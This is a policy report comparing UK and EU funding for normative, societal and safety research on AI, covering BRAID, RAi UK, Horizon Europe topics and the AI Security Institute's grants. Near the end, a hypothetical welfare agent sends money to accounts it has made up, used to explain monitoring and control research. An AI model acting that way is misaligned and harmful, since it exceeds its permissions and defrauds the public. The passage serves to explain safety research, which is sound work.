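Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams at the University of Sheffield led Public Voices in AI, a project on how far the public's views inform AI research, development and policy, and whose views are missing. Their team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes to AI to see which groups the studies had included, and surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers about what they thought of public input and whether they used it. The team also recruited community researchers to study the views of minority and excluded groups in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth.

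The team then ran its own competition, offering up to £195,000, about a quarter of its grant, to four projects in which under-represented groups took part. The recipients included the Workers' Observatory and the Migrants' Rights Network. By this stage the money had passed from UKRI to RAi UK, then to the research team, and then to community organisations. Each step brought the choice of question closer to the people whom AI affects, and an asylum seekers' group would have had little chance in a competition for grants of £2 million. But each step also used some of the money for administration and made it harder for UKRI to say what its money had funded.

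The main results were a framework for involving the public at each stage of an AI system's life, a workbook that organisations can use to assess themselves, a database of evidence and a report on past examples. The researchers distinguish forms of participation by how much power they give people, and acknowledge that different levels of engagement need different resources. A department with a benefits chatbot could use the framework to plan how it consults claimants, and to avoid claiming that a quick survey gave them control.

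This societal research is useful and supports the idea that governments should pay for fair procedures as well as conclusions. Most of it belongs to the epistemic side of alignment, because it helps organisations find out what people want. The department would still have to decide whether claimants should be able to veto the chatbot's design, or whether taxpayers' views should count equally. RAi UK says the findings on unequal harm in policing and welfare are "intended to inform" policy and industry codes, but it does not name a developer or department that has changed a system because of them.

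### BRAID

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) gives the arts and humanities a larger role. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) pays for the programme, and the University of Edinburgh runs it with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. BRAID's *Bridging Responsible AI Divides* gives the programme's budget as £15.9 million over the six years from 2022 to 2028. That is about £2.7 million a year, which is substantial for a council with £39 million for applicant-led research across all its subjects in 2026–27.

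Much of BRAID's work consists of fellowships that place academics with other organisations. The first round cost £2.4 million and paid for 17 fellowships, according to Carter's *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use*. That is an average of about £140,000 each. Many of the questions came from the hosts. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI*, Microsoft Research wanted to know how to create "joyful and empowering experiences with AI", Inter-Ikea asked how a company's culture affects the way it adopts AI, and the Scottish Parliament asked how to support its members in dealing with responsible AI. Microsoft could easily pay for research on its own question, but the Scottish Parliament's has no obvious commercial sponsor.

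Applicants could also propose their own research and find a partner for it. This makes BRAID more open to normative work than RAi UK's keystone competition, because a philosopher needs only one willing host rather than a consortium. India Education Diary's *University of Warwick Researcher Receives Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) Fellowship* reports that Sanjay Sharma of the University of Warwick won a fellowship for a project on inclusive futures and "radical ethics". The project's title suggests that it examines the values themselves, although this is weak evidence.

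More recent fellowships put researchers inside government. BRAID and the British Academy awarded seven in 2025, on subjects such as creative rights in the age of AI and trust in the media. Fellows have worked in DSIT, the culture department, the communications regulator Ofcom and a forum of digital regulators. The host departments helped design each fellowship to match their policy priorities, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*. In the 2026–27 round, too, fellows spend 12 months on policy areas the host has set out.

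A fellow working on creative rights can tell officials what artists could lose before the government decides whether AI companies need permission to train on artists' work. Most journal articles don't achieve that. But a host that helps choose the research questions can leave out uncomfortable ones. A welfare department under pressure to save money is unlikely to ask a philosopher whether its chatbot should take the claimant's side. DSIT has a further interest because it both hosts fellows and helps fund the scheme.

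When UKRI launched its AI strategy, it cited the government placements as evidence that AI investment has "transformative potential". It listed the hosts and the subjects but no decision that a fellow had influenced. Advice given inside a department is often not made public, so the fellows may have achieved more than the list shows. It would cost little to publish a short account of each fellowship, covering the question, the advice and what the department did with it.

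### The 2026 AI strategy

UKRI's AI strategy of February 2026 covers £1.6 billion of spending over four years. It has six priorities: developing the technology, using AI in research, skills, innovation and adoption, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. UKRI does not say how much each will receive. The launch statement gives sums for three investments, none of them in responsible AI: up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for computing capacity and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge. The government or UKRI had already announced all three.

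The economic argument for funding normative research depends on market failure, a term UKRI's strategy uses twice. UKRI promises to address "specific market failures" in order to "drive future national prosperity", and later to "address market failures to accelerate adoption". Both passages are about investors and customers who hold back from useful technology. That is a real problem, but research questions that no company will pay to have answered are a different one. UKRI comes closest to this second problem when it says it can ensure that responsible AI is integrated "beyond market capabilities". An official could use that phrase to justify a study of whom AI should serve, but nothing in the strategy requires one.

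The section on responsible AI is also mostly about deployment. By 2031 UKRI wants to see validated systems used in regulated sectors, British leadership on standards, and "policy, regulation and public trust" that are "adapted to an AI-enabled world". The wording is odd, because making AI deserve public trust would be a more natural aim than adapting public trust to AI. Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for UKRI's AI programme, mentions alignment in her foreword as an issue to "take account of", but it does not appear under any of the six priorities. Ethics specialists appear only under skills, where UKRI promises them better career paths.

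UKRI promised to publish a delivery plan "shortly". In July 2026, UKRI (2026) set out its plans for the whole organisation, with a short section on AI. The only specific project it lists under responsible AI is training for small and medium-sized companies, which BRAID will run. It also mentions work on global standards for "safer, greener AI". UKRI gives exact sums for new programmes elsewhere in the plan, including £52 million for centres that help companies adopt robots and £15 million for offshore wind, but none for responsible AI. Training small firms is worthwhile, and some will treat their customers better as a result, but it isn't research, and the trainers will need answers to normative questions that others have worked out.

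### What the new budget means for researchers' own questions

In December 2025, UKRI changed how it divides its money. It used to announce an overall budget for each research council. It now publishes council budgets only for applicant-led research, and allocates most of the rest by purpose. The government's priorities now shape the budget more directly, though ministers do not choose individual projects.

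| Budget | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research, total | £3,653m | £3,638m | 0% |
| Applicant-led research, AHRC | £39m | £45m | +15% |
| Applicant-led research, Economic and Social Research Council | £66m | £73m | +11% |
| Government and societal priorities, total | £1,924m | £2,176m | +13% |
| AI within those priorities | £143m | £397m | +178% |
| Support for innovative companies, total | £1,638m | £1,945m | +19% |
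| AI within that support | £101m | £127m | +26% |

The flat total for curiosity-driven research is less bad for philosophers and social scientists than it looks. Part of the dip after the first year comes from moving some funds to other headings. The applicant-led budgets of their two main councils grow faster than inflation, assuming inflation of 2%, though some of that growth replaces university funds that UKRI is phasing out. English universities will also receive about £8.9 billion over the four years in block grants based on research quality, which they can spend as they choose. Philosophy needs little equipment, so a university can use this money to support a philosopher's research without any panel approving the question.

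The bigger change is that the AI money is now in a single programme for all the councils, under the head of the engineering council. In 2026–27 the AI budget under government priorities is a little under four times what the AHRC has for applicant-led work in every subject from archaeology to music. By 2029–30 it will be almost nine times as large. A philosopher who wants to do substantial work on AI will have to apply to the AI programme. UKRI also plans to ask applicants under its priority and business headings how much private investment they expect to attract. A study of claimants' interests may attract none, and that could count against it with a programme director who is short of UKRI's three-to-one target.

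Some of the reforms could help her. UKRI plans to let reviewers give more weight to novelty in applicant-led competitions, with guidance due by January 2027, and the Economic and Social Research Council is launching five new schemes. UKRI says the new budgets cannot be directly compared with the old ones, so it will be hard to tell whether normative and societal research gains or loses overall. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (2025), which lobbies for research funding, has asked UKRI to do more to make the comparison possible. Paul Howarth of the Institute of Physics warned against "hasty cuts" to early-stage research that "may not drive instant reward" (Times Higher Education, *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, 2025).

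### After Responsible AI UK

UKRI described RAi UK as a four-year programme, which would end in 2027, but King's College London, one of its members, says it lasts five years. The keystone projects had to start by May 2024 and could last 47 months, so their funding should end by spring 2028. BRAID ends the same year. UKRI has not named a successor to either programme in its AI strategy or in the AI section of its delivery plan, but says it may put more money into existing programmes such as BRAID where they need it.

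RAi UK has moved closer to the government's agenda. In January 2026 it gave 11 projects almost £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each, under four headings: sustainability, the costs and benefits of deployment, skills, and engineering. RAI UK (2026) says these headings reflect "national needs and the UK Government's AI mission". The projects include good societal research, such as an Open University study of AI's effect on the gender pay gap. RAi UK had held town-hall meetings to choose its keystone themes, but it did not say that it had done the same for these headings. Its plans for the rest of 2026 begin with economic growth and the adoption of AI in the health service. Another heading in those plans, "breaking down barriers to opportunity", is also the name of one of the government's five missions.

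Regranting let researchers choose the questions, but only while the money lasted. A consortium whose grant is running out has good reason to show ministers that it is useful, and if it hopes for renewal, it may start choosing the questions it thinks the government would have chosen. The director of UKRI's AI programme is due to finalise further investment plans during 2026–27 and will have to decide whether to fund another consortium.

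## How the European Union writes the questions into its calls

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, gives researchers less say over the questions than RAi UK did. For research on social and industrial problems, European Commission officials usually write a short text, called a topic, that describes the question and lists the results they expect. Groups of organisations then compete to deliver those results. Researchers who want to choose their own question have to apply to other parts of the programme, chiefly the European Research Council (ERC).

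### From draft to score

The European Commission publishes its topics in work programmes that usually cover two years. Its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025) describes the final one, which is worth over €14 billion.

Officials draft the topics and discuss them with the member states before the Commission adopts them, and the wording can change in the process. An early draft, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Culture, Creativity and Inclusive Society*, included a €16 million topic on "lifelong learning of citizenship education and citizen participation". The final title was "Citizenship education as part of lifelong learning", with the same budget. The first title, which mentioned citizen participation, was a better fit for research on how citizens could take part in decisions about AI.

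Applicants normally need at least three independent organisations from different countries, including one in an EU member state. Successful bids average eight to twelve partners, according to *2026-2027 Horizon Europe Funding Opportunities*, the University of Cambridge's guide for its researchers. The guide warns that an application is unlikely to win unless it precisely matches the topic.

Independent experts score each proposal out of five for excellence, impact and implementation. The impact score ties a project closely to the Commission's text, because experts judge whether the team has a credible way of achieving the outcomes in the work programme and good plans for spreading and using the results. From 2026 they no longer consider the likely scale and significance of a project's contribution, according to Lenders's Commission presentation, *Cluster 2*. This could help philosophers,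 who can rarely predict how large an effect an argument will have, but it also gives experts less reason to reward a team for asking a more important question than the one in the topic.

The Commission has cut the number of topics by 35% compared with the 2023–2024 programme and shortened their descriptions. It has also added more "open topics", in which it sets the outcomes the research should achieve and lets applicants, such as philosophers, choose the methods.

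### A topic on generative AI and artists

One of the 2026 topics, HORIZON-CL2-2026-01-HERITAGE-04, is about how to make the market for creative work fair and transparent as generative AI spreads. Companies train generative AI on writing, pictures and music that are often under copyright, and its output can compete with the work of the people who made them. Each project has to contribute to all four of the Commission's expected outcomes, which appear in Fundit's *Towards a fair and transparent market for cultural and creative content*:

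- an analysis of what generative AI does to creators' pay, cultural diversity, audiences and markets
- standards and tools for tracing AI-generated content, managing rights, and supporting creators' consent and payment
- policy proposals that bring cultural and ethical considerations into AI development, including ways to distribute value fairly
- a tested framework for trying out new business models

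The analysis of pay and markets is societal research. The tracing tools are closer to responsible AI, and the business framework mostly helps an industry. The normative work is in the policy proposals, which require someone to say what a fair distribution would be.

Suppose an AI company sets aside €1 million to pay for the pictures in its training data. A picture agency owns four million of them and an illustrator drew forty. If the company pays the same for every picture, the illustrator gets about €10 and the agency gets the rest. If it pays each rights holder the same, each gets €500,000, which seems just as hard to defend. A project could instead try to reward skill, labour or influence on the model's output, but it would have to justify its choice.

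The topic also requires projects to strengthen creators' consent, control and compensation, so the Commission already assumes that creators should have more of all three. A philosopher would struggle to get a good impact score for defending the view, which some people hold, that a machine may learn from published pictures as freely as an art student does. The Commission can reply that European law already gives creators rights and that it needs help making those rights work. That is a fair reason to fund research on enforcement, but it leaves others to study the more basic question of whether machines may learn freely from published work.

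The topic has a budget of €12 million. In its early draft, the European Commission expected to fund three projects at €3 million to €4 million each. If ten partners shared €4 million equally, each would get €400,000, enough to fund a small team for a few years. One person might do the normative part of the project.

The partner who starts a consortium has a lot of influence over that job. Time Machine's *PARTNER SEARCH* advertised a bid for this topic led by i2CAT, a Barcelona research centre whose fields include mobile networks, cybersecurity and blockchain. The notice's keywords included "Blockchain" and "FairCompensation". A centre like i2CAT is better prepared to run a large European project than most philosophy departments, and Cambridge advises inexperienced applicants not to lead one. But if the engineers have already chosen a payment system, a philosopher who joins later may be limited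 to asking what fairness requires within that system.

Applications closed on 23 September 2026, and applicants should hear the result in February 2027, 14 months after the Commission published the topic. The winners may influence later work, because in a 2027 topic listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the Commission tells applicants to build on the projects it funds under HERITAGE-04. Those projects may have few results by then.

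### Culture and society against digital technology

HERITAGE-04 belongs to Cluster 2, on culture, creativity and inclusive society, which has about €697 million for 2026 and 2027. That money also has to fund research on child poverty, migration, endangered languages and stolen antiquities. Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. Ideal-ist (2025), a network that helps applicants for digital funding, puts the indicative budget for digital topics at €678.3 million across Cluster 4 and the new "horizontal" calls, which span several clusters. Digital topics alone have nearly as much money as all of Cluster 2.

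Only two of the 26 topics in Cluster 2's main 2026 call have AI in their titles. (A third, on "artistic intelligence", is about the arts.) Several others leave room for a societal question about AI:

| 2026 topic | Budget | Possible research on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair market for creative content | €12m | Effects on artists, and what they are owed |
| AI in creative work | €15m | Mainly how creative businesses can use AI |
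| Electoral integrity in the digital context | €12m | Effects of AI-generated content on elections |
| Government in transition | €8m | Effects of AI on public offices |
| Digital and media literacy | €12m | How people judge AI-generated content |
| Digital tools outside school | €12m | Effects of chatbots on learning and mental health |

Excluding the topic on AI in creative work, which is mostly about adoption, the budgets total €56 million. That is about 8% of the €678.3 million for digital topics, and the €12 million for HERITAGE-04 is less than 2%. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because the Cluster 2 money comes from a separate budget and covers one year rather than two, and projects under the last four topics may have little to do with AI.

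Cluster 4's largest AI topics are for developing technology, including €45 million for generative AI in priority industries and €38 million for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In 2027 the Commission plans to spend €44 million on a single project to develop advanced AI that is "safe and computationally efficient". The project will include technical safety research, which the EU AI Office also buys separately under contract. A topic on how people and AI will work together in manufacturing comes closer to a societal question, because how a factory divides work between them affects what its workers' jobs are like.

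The part of Cluster 4 called "human-centric innovation" mostly funds technology, though its name sounds more promising for a philosopher. Of its €95.8 million over the two years, €88.8 million is for virtual worlds and related internet technology. The other €7 million will help Europeans take part in writing international digital standards. That smaller sum may matter more for AI's values, because standards can determine whose rights a product has to respect, as Karen Yeung's British project found.

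The Commission offers more money to scientists who want to use AI. It has set aside about €90 million for a call on AI in science and promises at least €775 million more across the rest of the work programme. The total is about 70 times the budget of HERITAGE-04.

Cluster 2 does start from values. The European Commission says it will promote equality, freedom, human dignity, human rights and respect for cultural pluralism. These values have wider support than the military values behind ASIMOV, and the member states have accepted them in a treaty, but they can still conflict. A comedian may see an AI-generated video of a candidate as free expression, while the people it fools may see it as a threat to an honest election. A project on electoral integrity could count how many people such videos mislead, but it would also need a view on how much deception a free society should tolerate.

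The best opportunity for research on a benefits chatbot may come from a new partnership on social transformations and resilience. Research funders and ministries in 23 countries plan to spend €185 million to €200 million between 2027 and 2034, about 30% of it from the EU, and to hold at least six competitions. Lenders lists "changing norms in the delivery of welfare" among its subjects, and a fresh look at principles such as universality. A philosopher could reasonably ask under that heading whether a welfare office's chatbot should give more weight to the claimant's interests or the taxpayer's. But Britain is not among the 23 countries, and the partnership will have to divide its money among welfare, work, education and climate policy.

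### What a social science flag requires

The Commission wants the social sciences and humanities (SSH), which include ethics and law as well as economics and sociology, to contribute beyond Cluster 2. In the other clusters, it flags topics where it thinks SSH researchers could make an important contribution, so that they can find those topics in its funding database. A flagged topic usually includes a standard sentence requiring an "effective contribution" from SSH disciplines and the involvement of SSH experts and institutions, to increase the research's impact on society. *Opportunities for Researchers from the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Morazzo, Couvson-Liebe and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence repeatedly.

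The sentence does not set a minimum share of the budget or specify which discipline should take part. An economist who estimates demand for a hospital robot can satisfy it just as well as an ethicist who asks when a patient should be able to refuse the robot's help.

The Commission's first monitoring report on Horizon Europe covered 2021 to 2023. About 40% of topics in the six clusters had a social sciences and humanities (SSH) flag. ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration in the first years* (2025) puts the budget for these topics at €7.2 billion, or about 41% of the total, up from 33% in the previous programme, Horizon 2020. SSH partners took part in 88% of the projects and made up 22% of all partners.

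The €7.2 billion covers whole projects, including their engineers and laboratories. If SSH partners had received money in proportion to their numbers, they would have got about €1.6 billion, or 9% of the total for all six clusters. Even that figure would include economists and lawyers whose work was unrelated to AI. The other 12% of projects had no SSH partner, despite the requirement for an SSH contribution. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, concluded that policymakers still do not clearly understand what SSH researchers contribute to these projects.

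Accounts of Horizon 2020 seem to disagree about how much of the funding went to SSH partners. Research Council of Finland's *Social sciences and humanities played an important role* says that they received around 7% of the €30 billion for flagged topics. SwissCore's *Shaping Europe* puts their financial share at more than a fifth. Both could be right if the €30 billion was the budget for flagged and unflagged topics together, because about a third of the money went to flagged topics, and a fifth of a third is roughly 7%. If so, the flag made a considerable difference within flagged topics, but SSH researchers still received a small share of the total budget.

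The Research Council of Finland also reports that some of the largest amounts went to economics, business and marketing, and to political science, public administration and law. Humanities researchers received much less than social scientists. A high SSH total therefore doesn't reliably show how much the EU spends on philosophy.

### Whether the philosophers arrive too late

Many SSH researchers complain that technical teams bring them in late, to help people accept a product that engineers have already designed. In a hospital project, for instance, a sociologist might be asked to survey nurses about whether they like a new robot, even though the nurses would prefer that the hospital hire another nurse. The survey can help engineers make the robot friendlier, but the project has no budget for studying whether the hospital should have bought it.

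The Commission's own language gives some support to this complaint. In its monitoring report, it praises SSH for "better societal uptake of technologies in Europe", a phrase that makes the technology's success the goal. *SSH integration* (2025), a paper from EASSH, an alliance that represents these disciplines, argues that flagging has not produced the intended result. The alliance wants the Commission to write topics that are more open to SSH research questions and to include evaluators who understand them.

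EASSH tested the Commission's figures by sorting articles from EU-funded projects by the journal's field. Only 7.5% of Horizon Europe articles appeared in SSH journals, against 7.1% for Horizon 2020. The share for Cluster 4 was 7.2%. An increase from 33% to 41% in the money for flagged topics apparently made little difference to what researchers published.

This method probably understates the contribution. If a philosopher and a computer scientist write a paper for a computing journal, it counts as computing. Engineers also tend to publish many short papers, while a historian may spend the whole grant on one book. The Cluster 2 result gives reason to doubt the measure. Only 59% of the cluster's articles counted as SSH, down from 76% in the nearest equivalent under Horizon 2020, although the Commission requires an extensive SSH contribution to its topics. EASSH also has an interest in finding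 a shortage, since it lobbies for these disciplines. Still, its method allows comparison over time, which the Commission's figures do not, because the Commission has changed its method.

The Commission replies that researchers in the social sciences and humanities (SSH) should help from the start. Lenders recommends that they work with technical partners while writing the proposal, and the 2026 programme includes a €3.5 million topic on improving this cooperation. The Commission's page *SSH integration* presents SSH expertise as a way to understand what society needs, not only to win support for technology.

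There is also a good practical argument for putting philosophers in engineering projects. Engineers may never read even an excellent paper by a philosopher with a separate grant, but a philosopher in their design meetings can persuade them to drop a bad idea before they have worked on it for two years. This works only if the team is free to change the design. The Commission could check that by asking each flagged project to name one decision that SSH researchers would help make, and to report at the end what happened.

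### European Research Council grants

The ERC is the main alternative for researchers who do not want to fit their question to a set topic. It accepts proposals in any field, usually from a single researcher with a host university, and selects them on scientific excellence alone. Its standard grants last up to five years and range from about €1.5 million for researchers near the start of their careers to €2.5 million for established ones. A philosopher can use one to study whose interests a chatbot should put first without adding a software prototype or recruiting partners. She can also change her mind partway through without holding up a partner who needs a list of ethical requirements from her.

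Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, used an ERC grant to study what happens to legal protection when software takes over some functions of written law. A claimant can argue that an official has misread a written rule, but may have nobody to argue with when an office has turned the rule into code and the software refuses the claim. Her project, whose topic she could choose herself, combined a societal question about institutions with a normative one about what the law ought to protect.

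This freedom comes with strong competition, and a proposal on AI's values competes with proposals on everything else the panel covers. The ERC reserves no money for the subject, so good applicants could win several such grants one year and none the next. A philosopher also has to persuade a panel of scholars that her question is new and ambitious, and some useful questions are neither. For example, working out when a welfare office's chatbot should mention a second benefit might help thousands of claimants without impressing the panel.

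British researchers can apply too, because the UK is associated with Horizon Europe. The next call for established researchers opens in May 2027, according to the University of Cambridge. Researchers who need more than five years of support may have to look to national funders, such as the Dutch one that pays for centres lasting up to ten years.

### VALAWAI

The European Innovation Council (EIC), which backs risky new technology, has funded a more technical approach. Its VALAWAI project, short for "value-aware artificial intelligence", began in 2022 under a funding challenge called Awareness Inside, which offered up to about €4 million per project. Officials chose the theme of awareness in machines, and the applicants chose to focus on awareness of values.

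The team, led by the Spanish National Research Council, set out to build tools for AI systems that detect when a decision involves values and take them into account. It drew on a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes share information through a common workspace, and on psychological research into how people make moral decisions. Its test areas were social media, social robots and medical decisions.

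Part of the method is to break a value down, step by step, into terms concrete enough for a computer to check. For a benefits chatbot, "fairness" might become "people in the same circumstances get the same answer" and "people hear about every benefit for which they seem to qualify". Software could then compare two designs of the chatbot on both counts. Making the value concrete is useful because people who agree about fairness in general often discover that they disagree about a particular case. But if one design does better on equal answers and the other on telling people about benefits, someone has to decide which matters more.

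The project has mainly produced formal models, prototypes and software components. These make values easier to state and test, which is worth paying for, and they could help philosophers see what their theories imply in practice. They do not provide evidence that any hospital or social media company treats people better. VALAWAI also had to produce technology because its money came from the EIC, which would have been unlikely to fund the same researchers to spend four years studying which values a medical system should follow.

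### What ended in 2020 and what could change in 2028

Until 2020 the EU had a programme for this kind of question, called Science with and for Society. It was the part of Horizon 2020 that dealt with research ethics, public participation and the responsibilities of scientists, and it had a budget of about €462 million over seven years. It funded two large projects on the ethics of AI, SIENNA and SHERPA. Researchers from both helped write the ethics guidance that the Commission now gives to applicants who plan to develop AI under Horizon Europe.

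Horizon Europe has no separate programme of this kind. The Commission decided to spread the same concerns across all its research funding, and SSH flagging is part of that approach. This is better in principle, since ethics matters as much in a robotics project as in a programme for ethicists, but researchers lost a programme in which the ethics of a technology could be the main subject of a grant. An ethicist in a flagged project has to work to the coordinator's timetable, whereas SIENNA's ethicists ran the project.

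In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034. A part called "Society" would get €7.6 billion, or a little over 4%. That is almost €1.1 billion a year, about three times what Cluster 2 has now. But Society would also pay for the EU's "missions", large campaigns on problems such as cancer and climate change, and for the New European Bauhaus, which promotes sustainable and attractive building. That could leave much less for research on society, and EASSH calls the arrangement "clearly unrealistic" unless Society pays only for such research.

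EASSH also objects that the proposal mentions societal challenges only under Society, while most of the money for applied research would go to four areas under competitiveness. The proposal keeps the general commitment to include SSH throughout, but under the existing commitment, 12% of flagged projects still had no SSH partner. EASSH wants the Commission to add societal challenges to the competitiveness areas and to have a better way of measuring SSH contributions ready before the first calls.

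The proposal would do more for researchers who choose their own questions, raising the budget for the part that includes the ERC from about €25 billion to about €44 billion. If ERC panels keep funding philosophers at the present rate, more philosophers will be able to study what AI should value, though none of the increase is set aside for this. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the programme before it can start, and either could ask for a separate budget for ethics like the one that ended in 2020.

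## What national AI safety institutes fund

Some national AI safety institutes pay outside researchers as well as running their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has run three grant programmes worth about £36 million in total, with some of the money coming from companies, foundations and other governments.

| Programme | Total | Size of grant | Projects | Main kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
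| Systemic Safety Grants | About £4m | Up to £200,000 | 20 | Mixed |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | 25 to 100, judging by the sums | Technical safety and security |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | £50,000 to £1m | About 60 | Technical safety |

### From safety to security

The UK's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). It now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its list of tasks includes evaluating threats to national security and public safety, and developing safeguards, but omits fairness, jobs and elections.

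The institute's grant programmes before and after its change of name differ in the same way as the names. It announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to help society cope with failures of AI in places such as hospitals and banks. It opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, a few weeks after the change, for research on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described the fund's subjects as "critical to the UK's national security". Two programmes are weak evidence of a change in policy, but researchers would have seen less room in the second for studying AI's effects on society.

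There is a good case for putting security first. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham disclosed that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays many British benefits. The government took some services offline, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Claimants can't use a benefits chatbot, however fair, while attackers have disabled it. But security doesn't make a chatbot fair, and an institute concerned with security has less reason to fund research into whether it is.

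### Systemic Safety Grants

A systemic risk comes from how AI systems interact with institutions and markets. Suppose ten banks use the same model to decide when to sell shares. Each bank has tested the model and found it reliable, but if the model makes a mistake, all ten sell at once and prices collapse. No single bank would gain enough from research on this risk to justify paying for it.

The AI Security Institute received over 300 applications for its first grant programme and funded 20 of them, less than 7%. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the business agency Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. A panel led by the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group then judged those on merit and potential impact. The institute made the final selection itself, as it explains in *Strengthening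 AI Resilience*, whereas UKRI had left that choice to the RAi UK consortium.

Judging by their titles, about six of the 20 projects are mainly technical safety research, seven are on responsible AI, six are on societal questions and one is on normative questions. Another reader could classify several of them differently, since one title can cover more than one kind of work. The technical projects include an Oxford study of AI agents that operate a computer for their users, and the responsible AI projects include one on supervising language models in clinics.

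Companies have little reason to fund the societal projects. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, for example, studied AI-generated disinformation during security incidents. After an attack in a town centre, someone might post fake pictures that blame a local minority, and a riot could start before the police have named a suspect. The police and the minority would both benefit from knowing how to respond, but the company whose software made the pictures might prefer that nobody studied the matter. A team at Queen Mary University of London studied what people in ordinary workplaces need to deal with AI's risks, and one at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin worked on "ethically informed" safety in the public sector, which could include a benefits office.

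These grants are small, and the institute expected results within about 12 months. A year is long enough to interview council staff about a new system but probably too short to learn whether the system changed how they treat the public. Cummings says the institute planned further rounds with larger awards.

### The project on hard choices

The normative project is "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford. Chang is known for the idea that two options can be "on a par", where neither is better but they are not equally good.

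Suppose a claimant can take a part-time job or start a training course, and after careful thought she finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £1 a week from the job would make it better, and she should take it. Yet she could reasonably still be undecided. This suggests that the options were never equal, and Chang would call them on a par.

Many AI systems choose by scoring each option. If the job and the course have the same score, an extra pound is enough to make the system recommend the job, with no sign that the choice was difficult. A system that could recognise parity might instead tell the claimant that the decision depends on what kind of life she wants, and leave it to her.

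The question of when a system should hand back a choice between values is normative, but it is also practical because engineers could build the answer into software. The institute says its portfolio includes improvements to "AI decision theory" that would make systems' choices safer, which probably refers to this project. If so, Hawes and Chang won safety funding for moral philosophy by showing that it could change how a machine behaves, and other philosophers could make the same kind of case. The model may show when a system should hand a decision back, but a welfare office would still have to decide whether the claimant or an official should make it.

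### The Challenge Fund

Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply to the Challenge Fund. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so its £5 million would pay for between 25 and 100 projects. The institute named four priority areas but also welcomed other topics relevant to developing AI safely and securely. The call therefore did not rule out normative proposals, though it did little to encourage them.

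The AI Security Institute's *Grants* makes additionality a condition of funding, stating that proposals should "offer research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". A philosopher studying whose interests a benefits chatbot should put first can easily argue this, because no company is offering to pay her. It is harder for a team studying how criminals get round a chatbot's safeguards, since the company that sells the chatbot may already pay for such tests. But applicants have an incentive to say they need the money, and reviewers can rarely check. The institute could learn more by asking rejected applicants a year later whether they did the research anyway.

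In the same sentence of the call, the funder also asks for "clear pathways to impact", which favors the security team instead. That team can say that a company will close the gap it finds, whereas the philosopher would need a welfare department willing to say in advance that it might change its chatbot.

Applicants hear within two to four weeks whether they have passed the first stage. Those who pass usually spend two weeks on a full application and receive a decision within four weeks. By comparison, Horizon Europe takes about five months to judge the 2026 topic on artists and generative AI. During the second stage, a member of the institute's staff works with each shortlisted team to improve its proposal. This helps newcomers who do not know what the institute wants, but it also lets staff steer a project towards their own interests before anyone has approved it.

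The institute pays monthly in arrears, and only after a team has reported on its milestones. A large university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a small charity that represents claimants may find that difficult. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The government launched the much larger Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, helped raise the total to £27 million by February 2026. Universities, charities and companies can apply, though companies face additional terms. Besides grants, the project offers computing time and introductions to venture capital investors. The economic case for a grant is weaker when a method can attract investors.

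The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms that the institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applicants won a grant, about the same as for the Systemic Safety Grants. The institute rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage and funded about six in ten of those it shortlisted. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

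If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The average could be lower, because in February 2026 the institute described the money as "available" and was planning a second round, which suggests that it had not yet committed everything. If the 60 projects had shared only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000. However, more than £27 million is now listed on the project's website as "awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

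The first stage of assessment matters most for an unusual proposal. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* promised first-stage results a week later. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. With more than 800 applications to assess, they are unlikely to have spent long considering whether a moral argument was relevant.

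### Two questions about security

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires relevant projects to address one of two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

Suppose a welfare department gives an AI agent access to its payment system, and the agent starts sending money to accounts it has made up. One technical safety project might produce a second program that checks each payment and blocks the bad ones. Another might produce a way of training the agent so that it never attempts such payments. The department needs both whether its policy is to favour claimants or to save money, and researchers can do the work without deciding which policy is right.

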